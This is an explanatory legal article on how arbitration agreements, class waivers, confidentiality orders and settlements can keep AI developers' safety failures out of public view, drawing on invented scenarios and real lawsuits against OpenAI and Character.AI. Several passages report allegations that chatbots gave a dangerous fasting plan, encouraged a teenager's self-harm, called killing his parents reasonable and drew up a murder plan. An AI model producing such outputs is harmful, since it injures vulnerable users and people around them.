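# How arbitration, secrecy clauses and confidential settlements hide safety failures at AI developers

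## What a legal dispute can reveal about an AI developer's safety

When an AI product injures someone, or a developer punishes an employee for raising a safety concern, the person harmed can often bring a legal claim. In the United States, the case can put facts about the company on the public record that outsiders had never seen. Whether it does depends largely on the contracts the parties accepted before the dispute and on how they choose to end it. A company can require its users and staff to take claims to arbitration, a private hearing in which a paid arbitrator, not a judge or jury, makes a binding decision. It can also pay for a confidential settlement, which ends the dispute and forbids the parties to reveal its terms and sometimes the underlying facts.

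A legal dispute can reveal five kinds of safety information: the existence of a complaint, its allegations, the company's internal documents, the outcome, and the pattern across complaints. These come out at different times, and a company can keep the others private after one becomes public.

### One dispute in open court

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a safeguard that ends conversations about extreme fasting and gives the user a helpline number. Users complain that it also interrupts ordinary diet questions. An engineer tests a looser version, finds that it lets through four times as many dangerous conversations, and writes a memo advising against the change, but the company makes it in March. In June, a 22-year-old user with an eating disorder follows a fasting plan from the chatbot and is hospitalized with heart damage. Nine other people have sent the company similar reports, but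 none of the ten knows about the memo or the other cases.

The user's lawsuit begins with a complaint, the document in which the person suing (the plaintiff) sets out what happened and which laws the company broke. The complaint goes into the court's file, where anyone can read it, so the dispute and the allegations normally become public on the first day. Lawyers often publicize complaints themselves. When Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, its press release linked to all three complaints (Tech Justice Law, 2026). A complaint is only one side's account, though, and this plaintiff can describe the chats and the injury but not the memo, which is still inside the company.

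Evidence about an AI developer's safety can come out in discovery, the stage of a legal dispute in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. But only the plaintiff's lawyers see it, because the parties usually exchange discovery material without filing it with the court, and a protective order often limits who else may see it.

The memo first has a real chance of becoming public when the parties file motions, which are requests for a ruling from the judge. The company might ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. If the plaintiff attaches the memo as an exhibit to oppose that request, it enters the court file, where outsiders can generally read it unless the judge seals it. Few civil cases reach trial, but if this one does, the engineer testifies in open court and the judgment makes the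 outcome public.

A pattern of harm can appear across disputes because complaints sit in public files, where people can find and compare them. In early 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits over mental health harms and suicides that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The cases came from at least four California counties and raised common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a law blog post, repeated a tally from the motion behind the order, according to which five of the eight cases discussed involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and two involved minors. The post warned that a motion is a partisan document,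 but anyone could have checked those numbers against the complaints without OpenAI's help. Thirteen lawsuits are a poor measure of how often a chatbot does harm, since many injured people never sue, but a regulator could use them to decide which safeguards to ask about.

### The same dispute in arbitration

Now suppose that the user, when opening an account, accepted a predispute arbitration agreement, which is a promise to take future claims to arbitration. Much then depends on the rules of the organisation that runs the hearing. The *2025 Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025) of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider, are a fair example.

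The user files a demand with the AAA rather than suing in court, so there is no public case file. Each side must hand over the documents it intends to rely on. The company is unlikely to rely on the engineer's memo, so the user has to request it. The arbitrator may order the company to produce documents that the user reasonably believes exist and that matter to the outcome. A request for "all tests of the fasting safeguard" might well succeed, but the arbitrator must also keep costs low and the case quick, and alone decides whether a party may file a written motion.

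Outsiders cannot attend the hearing. No transcript exists unless a party arranges and pays for one, and nobody may otherwise record the hearing unless the parties agree or the arbitrator directs it. The decision, called an award, comes with a brief written explanation unless the parties agree to do without one. The AAA publishes consumer and employment awards with the parties' names blacked out, along with quarterly information on its caseload, according to *The AAA's 2024–2025 Arbitration Rule Changes*. A reader might learn from an award that a chatbot company lost a case about a safeguard, but not which company it was.

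A dispute that goes to arbitration can still enter the public record in two ways. If the user sues first and the company then asks the judge to send the case to arbitration, the complaint normally stays in the court's file. The AAA's rules also allow a court to enter judgment on an award, so a winner who needs a court's help to collect may put the outcome on record. Arbitration therefore hides the most when the claimant goes straight to arbitration and the loser pays promptly.

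### Privacy and confidentiality

People often call arbitration secret without distinguishing privacy from confidentiality. Privacy means outsiders may not attend the hearing, while confidentiality means the parties may not talk about it. Arbitration is normally private, but it is confidential only if a contract, rule or order makes it so.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes arbitration as private on its page *Who We Are*, but says the parties can generally disclose the details unless they have agreed otherwise. Its confidentiality rule covers the AAA and the arbitrator but not the parties. The law firm Epstein Becker Green makes the same point about JAMS, another large arbitration provider, and notes that federal arbitration law does not require confidentiality either.

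So the injured user could talk to a newspaper after the hearing. But under the AAA's rules, a single party can ask the arbitrator for a confidentiality order, and the arbitrator can require one before the parties exchange confidential documents. A company with a damaging memo would presumably ask for one. The likely result is that the user may describe the injury but not the best evidence of its cause, and a reporter has no court file to check the story against.

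### The same dispute, settled early

An early settlement can hide more than arbitration does. If the company pays after the first letter from the user's lawyer, nobody files anything, and a confidentiality term can keep the rest secret. The memo stays inside the company, whereas in arbitration at least one outsider might have read it.

If the company settles a few weeks after the user sues, the complaint remains public, but discovery stops before it has produced much, and the court file usually ends with a dismissal that omits the settlement terms. Even less becomes public if the parties settle during arbitration. The arbitrator can write the terms into a "consent award", which the AAA keeps from the public unless the parties agree to release it.

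| | Open court | Arbitration from the start | Confidential settlement before filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a complaint exists | Public on filing | At most an entry in the provider's caseload data | Hidden |
| What it alleges | Public on filing | Hidden unless a party speaks | Hidden |
| Internal documents | Public if a party files them or uses them at trial, and the judge does not seal them | Seen by the claimant at most | Stay in the company |
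| Outcome | Public at judgment | Perhaps an award without names | Hidden |
| Pattern across complaints | Anyone can assemble it | The company sees it, outsiders see fragments | Only the company sees it |

The bottom row matters most for safety. The company is a party to every claim against it, so it knows about all ten users whichever route they take. The route determines whether anyone else can know about all ten.

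### Why courts enforce these agreements

Before 1925 American courts routinely refused to enforce agreements to arbitrate. Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act that year to make courts enforce them. Section 2 makes a written arbitration clause in a contract involving commerce "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable". Under an exception that lawyers call the saving clause, a court may still refuse to enforce the agreement on grounds that would defeat any contract, such as fraud or duress. Section 3 lets a party halt a lawsuit over a matter the agreement covers, and section 4 lets it get a court order sending the other side to arbitration. The Act also applies to employment contracts, except those of transport workers.

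Many arbitration agreements also contain a class waiver, a promise to bring claims only individually and not as part of a group. California courts used to strike down some of these waivers in consumer contracts as unconscionable, meaning unacceptably one-sided. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011). The customers in that case had sued over sales tax on phones they were supposed to get free. Their contract allowed claims only in an "individual capacity", as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) recounts. The Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides California's rule. The majority reasoned that class procedures would make arbitration slower and more formal and raise the risks for defendants.

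Workers then argued that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects their "concerted activities", made waivers of group claims illegal. One of them, Stephen Morris, a junior accountant at Ernst & Young, had agreed to individual arbitration but sued for unpaid overtime on behalf of colleagues nationwide. The U.S. Supreme Court decided his case and two like it in *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), and the workers lost, again by five to four. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the saving clause covers only defences that apply to all contracts, while the workers objected specifically to having to arbitrate one by one. The majority read the labour statute as protecting organising and collective bargaining, and noted that it does not mention class procedures. Gorsuch conceded that the policy was debatable.

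Both cases affect secrecy, though neither was about it. In a class action, the ten chatbot users could share one public court file, and one set of lawyers could demand the company's records on all of them. Under a class waiver, each user may instead have a separate closed file and an arbitrator who need not know about the other nine. *Concepcion* also limits what states can do about this, because the federal Act is likely to override a state law that singles out arbitration clauses.

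### Why agencies are free to sue but still need complaints

A private arbitration agreement does not stop the government from going to court. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). Eric Baker, a grill operator, had signed a job application that required any employment dispute to go to arbitration. Sixteen days into the job, he had a seizure at work, and Waffle House soon fired him. Baker complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, which sued in its own name. A lower court allowed the EEOC to seek an order changing the company's practices, but not money for Baker.

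The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Stevens thought it obvious that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". The EEOC had never agreed to arbitrate, and Congress had put it in charge of its own cases. Justice Thomas, dissenting, objected that the agency was doing for Baker what Baker had promised not to do. The majority's principle applies well beyond employment. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The state was not a party to any user's contract with the company.

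Freedom to sue is of little use to an agency that doesn't know where to look, and the EEOC relies on people to bring it charges. In the 2000 fiscal year, according to the opinion, it received 79,896 charges of discrimination, found reasonable cause in 8,248 and filed 291 lawsuits. Stevens worried in a footnote that if people under arbitration agreements could win nothing for themselves through the agency, fewer would come forward, and the charges that did arrive would be a distorted sample. A private settlement can also weaken a case, because it limits what the EEOC can recover for the worker who accepted it.

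AI regulators seem to be in a worse position than the EEOC to learn of disputes. A worker with a disability discrimination claim has to go to the EEOC before suing, so the agency hears of the dispute early, whether it ends in court, arbitration or a settlement. A user injured by a chatbot has no general duty to notify any agency.

Regulators therefore depend on three groups of people who choose to speak. The first is users and their families, who have the chat logs and know the injury but rarely know what the company changed or why. They are the plaintiffs in most of the ChatGPT suits. One is the mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

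In the invented case, only employees and contractors have seen the memo and the nine other reports, so only they could have warned a regulator in March, three months before the user went to hospital. They are also the people most likely to have signed both an arbitration agreement and a promise of secrecy as a condition of the job.

Disputes can also involve outsiders who never signed an agreement with the developer. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and drew up a plan for her to kill him. A person in the husband's position is not a party to the contract that governs her chats, so he can normally bring his own claim in open court. But he also starts with the least information, because he has no chat logs or internal memos and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

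## Arbitration agreements with employees and applicants

A person accepts OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting a job application or ticking a box on the application screen, so even rejected applicants have agreed to it. The agreement covers disputes over the application, the employment and its end. It also binds OpenAI if the company has a claim against the employee.

### What an OpenAI employee gives up

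OpenAI's arbitration agreement covers nearly every kind of employment claim, including claims about whistleblowing, health and safety, and retaliation. A safety researcher who thinks OpenAI fired them for raising a safety concern therefore normally has to take the case to an arbitrator. The arbitrator also decides challenges to the agreement's validity, including claims that it is unfair. Judges decide only disputes about the agreement's limits on group claims and about the federal law that exempts sexual harassment cases from arbitration.

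A claim starts with a written demand to OpenAI that sets out the facts. A 30-day cooling-off period follows, in which either side can insist on a settlement meeting. After that, the parties try to agree on an arbitrator, and the arbitration provider JAMS takes over if they fail. The dispute can therefore go at least a month without any court or arbitration provider having a record of it, and a settlement in that time leaves no such record. If the parties pick their own arbitrator, the case may not appear in a provider's caseload data.

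Before the hearing, each side may depose (question under oath) three fact witnesses and any expert the other side plans to use. It may also send ten written questions, request documents and subpoena outsiders, and the arbitrator can allow more. Federal courts normally allow ten depositions and 25 written questions. Three witnesses could be enough to show why OpenAI dismissed one person, but probably not enough to show that managers across the company routinely waived safety tests, which would matter more to a regulator.

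The agreement also bars class actions and forbids combining different employees' cases. If many people file similar claims together, the American Arbitration Association's mass arbitration rules apply, but OpenAI's terms prevail where the two conflict.

Even a clear win in arbitration does little for colleagues, because the award does not bind the parties on the issues in any other employee's case. In court, a judge can sometimes stop a company that has lost on a question of fact from contesting it again against the next plaintiff. Under OpenAI's terms, if an arbitrator finds that the company skipped a required test, the next researcher who brings a claim has to prove it again.

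California's Private Attorneys General Act offers a partial way around these agreements by letting a worker seek penalties for labor law violations that also affected colleagues. OpenAI's agreement sends the worker's own part of such a case to arbitration and pauses the rest in court until the arbitrator decides whether the worker was a victim. In the meantime, the complaint can at least remain in a public court file.

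### What the agreement leaves open

Employees remain free to report to any government agency, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against them for filing a claim with one. Federal agencies may also decide claims and award remedies that would otherwise go to arbitration. The agencies the agreement names as examples include the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. None of them mainly tests AI models, so a researcher may have the right to report a safety concern but no obvious agency to report it to.

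Agency cases can produce public documents. In a published settlement with OpenAI, the Department of Justice said it had found that the company required people to apply by mail for jobs tied to sponsoring foreign workers for permanent residence, although it accepted other applications electronically. OpenAI denied the allegations. The case did not concern AI safety, but both the finding and the denial are public.

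The agreement also leaves employees free to talk about claims of discrimination, harassment, retaliation or sexual abuse. Safety is not on that list, but the agreement doesn't stop employees from discussing it, because it contains no general duty of silence. A separate non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which the arbitration agreement does not cancel, is more likely to restrict them. Either side may ask a court for a temporary order to enforce an "agreement designed to prevent irreparable harm", and a company would presumably argue that an NDA is one.

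The agreement lets some claims go to court, including whistleblower claims that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, excludes from predispute arbitration. It also exempts certain claims against defense contractors, sexual harassment cases if the employee prefers court, and any other dispute that a federal statute expressly excludes from arbitration. It has no matching exemption for claims under state whistleblower laws, and a state would struggle to create one because of how the Supreme Court read the Federal Arbitration Act in *Concepcion*.

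### What the JAMS rules add

If the parties can't agree on an arbitrator, the JAMS employment rules provide a way to choose one. The rules do not require the employee to stay silent, but the 2014 edition lets the arbitrator issue orders to protect trade secrets or "other sensitive information" (JAMS, 2014), which is broad enough to cover a failed safety test. The employee gets written reasons for the decision, and the parties cannot agree to waive them if the employer made arbitration a condition of the job.

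JAMS (2009) also declines compulsory employment arbitrations that don't meet its minimum standards. The employee must be able to get any remedy a court could award, exchange core documents with the employer, take at least one deposition, and pay no more than the initial case fee. OpenAI allows three depositions, which exceeds the minimum. JAMS accepts cases that meet the standards, but does not encourage employers to make arbitration a condition of employment.

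JAMS keeps no official record of what the parties file, and it retains electronic filings for only 30 days after a case ends (JAMS, 2021). A regulator that hears of an old case would have to get the documents from the parties.

JAMS (2024) has special rules for AI disputes that would bar an employee from discussing the case, since the parties and their lawyers must "strictly maintain in confidence all details" of it. Only experts may inspect a model or its training data, in a secure environment that the company sets up. OpenAI's agreement names the employment rules instead, so the AI rules don't bind its staff. Another developer could try to impose the AI rules by naming them in its contract, and some employers outside the field already explicitly call for confidential arbitration.

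### A researcher dismissed over a skipped test

Suppose a developer uses OpenAI's terms. One of its safety researchers learns that the company is about to release a model without testing whether it can break into computer networks, although company policy requires the test. The researcher objects by email, and a manager replies that the launch date cannot move. Three weeks later the company dismisses the researcher, who claims retaliation.

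In arbitration, the public may learn that the complaint exists if the researcher talks about it or if JAMS runs the case and lists it in its caseload data. The allegations are in the demand, which goes to the company, not a court. The researcher may say publicly that the company retaliated, but explaining why means describing an unreleased model and an internal test, and an NDA may well cover both.

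The researcher can ask for the manager's email in discovery and will probably get it, but can't share it outside the arbitration if the arbitrator has issued a confidentiality order. Both sides receive the arbitrator's written opinion, which JAMS keeps confidential unless one of them asks a court to enforce or overturn it. If the company dismissed two other people for similar objections, each has a separate case and may not know about the others.

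Most information about safety failures therefore leaves the company through reports to an agency. The arbitration agreement would not prevent the researcher from making a report on or before the day of the dismissal. But the agency would receive one person's account, without the documents and testimony that a lawsuit might later add to the court record.

A predispute arbitration agreement cannot, however, keep a Sarbanes-Oxley claim out of court. That law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud. Skipping a test is not fraud in itself, but the researcher's objection might qualify for protection if the company had told investors that it ran the test on every model.

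The researcher would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. Once the researcher sued, the allegations in the court complaint would normally be public, the email could be filed as an exhibit, and the two former colleagues could find the case. A judgment would make the outcome public too. Claims under state law would still go to arbitration where possible, because OpenAI's terms split mixed cases.

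The researcher's access to court depends on what the company told its investors, and hardly at all on how dangerous the model was. This is an odd way to decide which safety disputes the public hears about. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a separate exemption from arbitration agreements for AI safety reports.

### Other developers

Google took the opposite approach to OpenAI. After a mass employee walkout in November 2018 over its handling of sexual harassment, it made arbitration optional for harassment claims, and in February 2019 it said it would end mandatory arbitration for all employee disputes. Under that policy, the researcher in the example could sue in open court. But Google formed Google DeepMind, its present AI lab, four years later, and a company can withdraw a policy it adopted by announcement. The decision is therefore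 stronger evidence that a large developer can operate without mandatory arbitration than of what a Google DeepMind researcher signs today.

Microsoft in 2017 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2018 made narrower changes that exempted only sexual harassment claims from mandatory arbitration. Meta has since used arbitration against a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, but to enforce an agreement she signed when she left. It is unclear what Meta and Microsoft now require for safety claims, or what terms Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) set. The law professor Cynthia Estlund noted in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018) that employers have no legal duty to publish their arbitration procedures.

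*The growing use of mandatory arbitration* (Economic Policy Institute, 2018) reports a 2017 survey of 627 private workplaces by the labor researcher Alexander Colvin. He found that 56.2 percent of nonunion private-sector employees nationally, or about 60.1 million people, were subject to mandatory arbitration, up from about 2 percent in 1992. The practice was more common in California (67.4 percent of workplaces) and in companies with at least 5,000 employees (67.7 percent). A large Californian employer was therefore more likely than not to require arbitration, but a 2017 survey is weak evidence about any one AI company in 2026.

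### The case for arbitration

Advocates mainly argue that arbitration is faster than court, cheaper for the employee, and safer for technical secrets. *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), a promotional article by the law firm Goodwin, says that arbitration under the JAMS AI rules takes months, while an average federal civil case takes nearly three years. That difference matters to someone who has lost a job. OpenAI pays the arbitrator, and the employee pays no more than it would cost to file in court.

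One argument for arbitration is that a court can order an AI company to hand its opponent secrets such as training data, model designs or algorithms. Goodwin cites a case in which a court made OpenAI produce a disputed training dataset over its objections. But the court also required the data to stay under seal, which suggests that courts can protect secrets. The argument seems strongest for a dispute between two companies over how a model works. A dismissed researcher mostly needs emails, test plans and personnel records, and a judge can seal the few pages that would help a competitor.

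Around 2000, law professor Samuel Estreicher and others argued that arbitration helps employees who would never get a hearing in court. They compared litigation to a lottery with large prizes for a few, and said ordinary workers would do better with smaller but more accessible remedies. Estlund calls this plausible on the evidence of the time, which came disproportionately from executives who had negotiated their own agreements.

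Later figures were less encouraging. Estlund cites a study of American Arbitration Association cases that ended between 2003 and 2013. Employees won something 19.1 percent of the time, compared with 29.7 percent in federal job discrimination cases. The median award was $36,500 in arbitration and $176,426 in those federal cases. She warns that such comparisons are hotly contested, since courts dismiss many weak cases early and little is known about settlements. Even so, the figures offer little support for the advocates' expectation that arbitration would widen access to justice.

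### The claims nobody files

Estlund's main finding is that very few people use arbitration. In 2016 workers filed 2,879 cases with the American Arbitration Association under employer-written agreements. The association handles about half of such cases. Estlund estimates the national total at 5,126, while Colvin doubles the association's number to get 5,758. By Colvin's figure, about one covered employee in 10,400 files a claim each year.

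To judge whether that is low, Estlund estimated how many claims the same workers would bring if they used arbitration as readily as others use the courts. She started with about 26,300 federal employment lawsuits by private-sector workers in 2016 and added a colleague's estimate of 195,000 state court suits. She then added 350,000 people covered by group suits over pay, assuming 7,000 such suits with 50 people in each, for a total of 571,300 court claims.

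If the 56 percent of workers under arbitration agreements claimed at the same rate, they would bring between 320,000 and 727,000 claims a year. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the people who went to court had also signed an agreement. Subtracting the actual filings leaves 315,000 to 722,000 "missing" claims. By this estimate, well under 2 percent of the expected claims ever reach an arbitrator. (The Economic Policy Institute report attributes a lower estimate to her, of 206,000 to 468,000 expected claims, which differs from her published article.)

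These numbers are rough. About three-fifths of the court total comes from the assumption about group pay suits, which have little to do with a dismissed safety researcher. Without those suits, the expected number falls to between roughly 124,000 and 282,000, and actual filings are still only 2 to 5 percent of it. Counting only federal lawsuits narrows the gap much more, since Estlund's first estimate on that basis was 14,700 to 33,500 expected claims. But that count leaves out state court cases, and California lawyers file most of their employment suits in state court.

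Estlund also considers two possible explanations for the gap that she cannot measure. Employers with arbitration agreements may break the law less often than others, or may settle more complaints internally before anyone files. She doubts that early settlement explains more than a fraction of the gap. *Where Have All the Claims Gone?* (Malin 2018) quibbles with parts of her article but finds its case compelling. The exact total deserves little weight, but arbitration agreements do seem to reduce the number of claims filed.

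She attributes this to lawyers turning the cases down. Most people need a lawyer to bring an employment claim, and the lawyer is often paid out of what the client wins. Employees' lower odds and smaller awards in arbitration make many cases not worth taking. Damning evidence is also much less useful in arbitration. If a jury could see an email in which a manager put the launch date ahead of a safety test, the company would risk a very large verdict and bad publicity, so it would have a strong reason to settle. It has less to fear from an arbitrator reading the same email in private.

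This effect is probably weaker for AI researchers than for hourly workers. Their salaries and shares can make a single claim large enough to interest a lawyer, and they can more easily afford to pay one. But they work in a small field where a reputation for suing could hurt their careers, which would discourage claims in court as well as in arbitration. Neither Estlund nor Colvin has separate figures for AI developers.

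The low claim rate also makes it hard for a regulator to interpret an absence of claims. *A New Strategy for Regulating Arbitration* (Sanga, 2019) argues that confidential arbitration keeps a state from knowing whether employers respect employees' rights. At Colvin's national rate, a developer with 5,000 covered employees would face about one arbitration claim every two years, on any subject from unpaid bonuses to retaliation. Such a company would probably go a year without a whistleblower claim whether or not it punishes people who object to skipped tests.

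## Arbitration clauses in chatbot terms of use

OpenAI requires users outside Europe to take disputes to arbitration, as it does its employees. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, a person agrees to this by using ChatGPT. The clause covers any claim about the service or the terms, even one that arose before the terms existed. A user can opt out through an online form within 30 days of opening an account. Users also have 30 days to reject a later change to the arbitration terms, but they remain bound by the version they accepted earlier.

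### From a complaint to a hearing

In the invented example, a 22-year-old went to hospital after following a chatbot's fasting plan. If the company uses OpenAI's terms, the user first sends it a notice through another online form, and the two sides have 60 days to negotiate. Either side can insist on a settlement conference in that time. The legal deadline for bringing a claim pauses, so the user does not lose the claim by waiting.

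If the talks fail, the user can file a claim with National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), a private provider. A single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a California lawyer, normally holds the hearing by video. The user gives up a jury trial and cannot join a class action. The terms themselves do not require confidentiality, though NAM's rules or the arbitrator might.

OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone on the free version could recover at most $100, and someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, which would cover little of the cost of treating heart damage. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, and OpenAI acknowledges that some states don't allow limits on certain damages. An arbitrator could refuse to apply the limit, but a lawyer deciding whether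 to take the case has to consider that the arbitrator might enforce it.

Some disputes can still reach a public courtroom. The user can bring an individual claim in small claims court, and the courts in San Francisco can rule on whether the arbitration clause is enforceable, a question OpenAI's employees mostly have to put to the arbitrator. A court also hears requests for "public injunctive relief", an order that mainly protects the general public, such as one requiring the company to restore the fasting safeguard. But the user has to finish arbitrating everything else first, which delays the remedy that matters most for other people's safety.

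OpenAI still had this version of the terms on its website in July 2026, and in late November its *Informal Dispute Resolutions* form gave the same 60 days and the same right to opt out. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, have no arbitration clause or class waiver. Those users can go to their local courts, and the $100 cap applies only to business use. OpenAI already offers ChatGPT to millions of people without private arbitration, so it is hard to argue that a consumer chatbot needs it, although lawsuits may well cost the company less in Europe than in the United States.

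### When many users file at once

Lawyers responded to class waivers with mass arbitration, in which they file many similar individual claims at once. Arbitration providers charge fees for each case, and companies often have to pay most of them. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' writing, thousands of nearly identical claims can leave a company owing millions of dollars in administrative fees. The company may prefer to settle before an arbitrator hears any of the cases.

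Defense lawyers object that mass arbitration works just as well for bad claims as for good ones. *Private Power, Public Harm* (McTigue and Slawe 2025), a paper for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls it a "shakedown". The critics have a point, since companies owe the same fees whether or not the claims have merit. But the companies wrote the contracts that require people to file separately, and they could avoid the fees by allowing class actions.

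Companies have responded to mass arbitration claims with grouping clauses. Suppose 120 users with the same law firm all file claims about the fasting safeguard within 90 days. OpenAI's terms group 25 or more similar claims into batches of up to 50, so NAM would form batches of 50, 50 and 20. Each batch gets one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. There would be three private hearings and no public trial, and NAM would charge three sets of fees instead of 120. If a batch cost the same as a single case, total fees would fall by 97.5 percent.

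Some people can still see the pattern when claims are grouped. The law firm knows about all 120 users, and an arbitrator who hears 50 similar cases is more likely to spot a design fault than one who hears only one. The clause mainly removes the financial pressure on the company to settle or fix the product. It also allows three arbitrators to reach different conclusions about the same safeguard, with no published ruling to reveal the conflict.

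Outsiders are most likely to hear of a mass arbitration if the lawyers advertise for clients or one side goes to court over the fees. Court papers in a fee dispute would normally show how many people had filed and what they alleged. Such a dispute is one of the few ways the pattern could become public, and a grouping clause makes one less likely by cutting the fees.

Judges can refuse to enforce a grouping clause, for example because claimants would have to wait so long that many would give up. OpenAI's terms would then send the claimants to individual arbitration. But if a ruling would allow a class action, the whole dispute section lapses, including the duty to arbitrate. OpenAI would apparently rather face a class action in court than one before an arbitrator, whose mistakes are much harder to correct on appeal.

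### How other companies' terms compare

Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, has stricter terms than OpenAI in some respects. It last updated them on August 27, 2025, and ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found the same version online in October 2026. The details in the table come from Terms.Law (2026), an automated review that quotes some clauses and paraphrases others.

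| | OpenAI outside Europe | OpenAI in Europe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where disputes go | Arbitration with NAM | Local courts | Arbitration with JAMS |
| Right to opt out | 30 days | Not needed | 30 days |
| Confidentiality | No duty in the terms | Ordinary court rules | Proceedings are confidential |
| Many similar claims | Batches of up to 50, from 25 claimants | No special rule | Test cases, from 75 claimants |
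| Liability cap | $100 or the past year's payments | No fixed cap for personal use | $100 or what the user paid |
| Deadline for a claim | Set by law | Set by law | One year |

Of these terms, the confidentiality clause most limits what the public can learn about safety. A ChatGPT user who loses in arbitration can probably still warn others about what happened, while a Character.AI user risks breaching the contract by describing the proceedings. The one-year deadline could also prevent some families from bringing a claim, because a parent may not find a child's chats until long after the harm began.

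Terms.Law also lists arbitration with an opt-out for Anthropic's chatbot Claude but does not quote the clause, so anyone with a claim would need to check Anthropic's own terms.

A company can also restrict group claims without arbitration. The 2026 terms of the social network X, which offers SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok, send disputes to courts in Tarrant County, Texas, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. They still bar class actions in many cases. (SpaceXAI has its own terms.) Under a contract like X's, injured users could sue in open court but might each have to file a separate lawsuit.

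### A.F. against Character.AI

In December 2024, two mothers sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a federal court in Texas. Court papers identify one mother as A.F., her autistic 17-year-old son as J.F., and the other mother's 11-year-old daughter as B.R. The complaint alleged that the company's chatbots had encouraged J.F. to cut himself, involved him in sexual conversations, and told him that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The allegations became public when the mothers filed the complaint, but no court had ruled on whether they were true by the time the parties announced a settlement.

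Character.AI asked the judge in March 2025 to send the case to arbitration, in a motion that A.F. later gave to the Senate (A.F., 2025, *Testimony of A.F*). The company wrote that the claims had no legal merit, but it argued only about who should decide them. J.F. had ticked a box accepting the terms in July 2023, and B.R. had clicked past a notice in August 2024. Under those terms, the arbitrator would decide "all issues", including whether the arbitration clause was enforceable.

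The mothers wanted to cancel any such contract because their children were minors. In most of the United States, a minor's contract is valid until the minor cancels it. Character.AI's lawyers therefore mainly argued that the contracts existed, so an arbitrator, not the judge, had to decide whether the children could cancel them. They relied on *K.F.C. v. Snap Inc.* (2022), in which a federal appeals court treated being a minor as a defense to a contract, not as an obstacle to forming one.

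The company also argued that the children had lost the right to cancel, because a minor can't keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations. Someone had used B.R.'s account on December 31, 2024, three weeks after the lawsuit began. To show how harmful the product was, the mothers had stated in their complaint that J.F. would go back to the app at the first chance he got. The company cited this as evidence that he still wanted the service.

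Google and the two founders made a similar request on the same day. They relied on Character.AI's terms, which they had not signed, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025).

The mothers responded that the clause was "buried" in the terms and that the company couldn't enforce it against children, but they agreed to let an arbitrator decide that question. MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) quotes their complaint that a "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them no practical choice. A.F. and her lawyers explained in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI could have appealed at once if the judge had refused to order arbitration, and that the company had said in its motion that the case would then have to stop until the appeal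 was over. Winning in court could therefore have delayed the family's case more than going to the arbitrator.

Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration on April 23, 2025. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) describes his brief order, which referred only to reasons he had given orally.

In September, A.F. told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had "tried to silence" her by holding the family to a contract that capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company refused to take part after she started arbitration, and that it made her son, J.F., answer questions under oath while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him. According to the written answers, the company also paid the arbitrator's fees late and questioned J.F. for at most ten minutes. This is one side's account,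 and no court has tested it.

The dispute at that stage was over whether an arbitrator or a judge would hear the case. The company's motion does not mention the $100 cap, offer the family $100 or ask the judge to limit damages. A.F. was still right to see the cap as a danger, because it might have applied if the contract had remained in force.

The arbitrator ruled in the family's favor that autumn. A.F.'s lawyers said the arbitrator found the clause unenforceable against her son, but Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports a finding that the claims fell outside the clause. The first finding could help almost any child who used the app, while the second would help only those with similar claims. An arbitrator's ruling would not normally bind the next arbitrator, whichever finding was made.

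One child's claims returned to court in October 2025, after about six months on hold. On January 6, 2026, the two sides asked the court to pause the case again because of a settlement, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). The arbitration clause took up about half of the 13 months in which A.F.'s lawyers might have obtained the company's internal documents and used them in court. It never hid her allegations, which were in the court file and which she repeated in the Senate.

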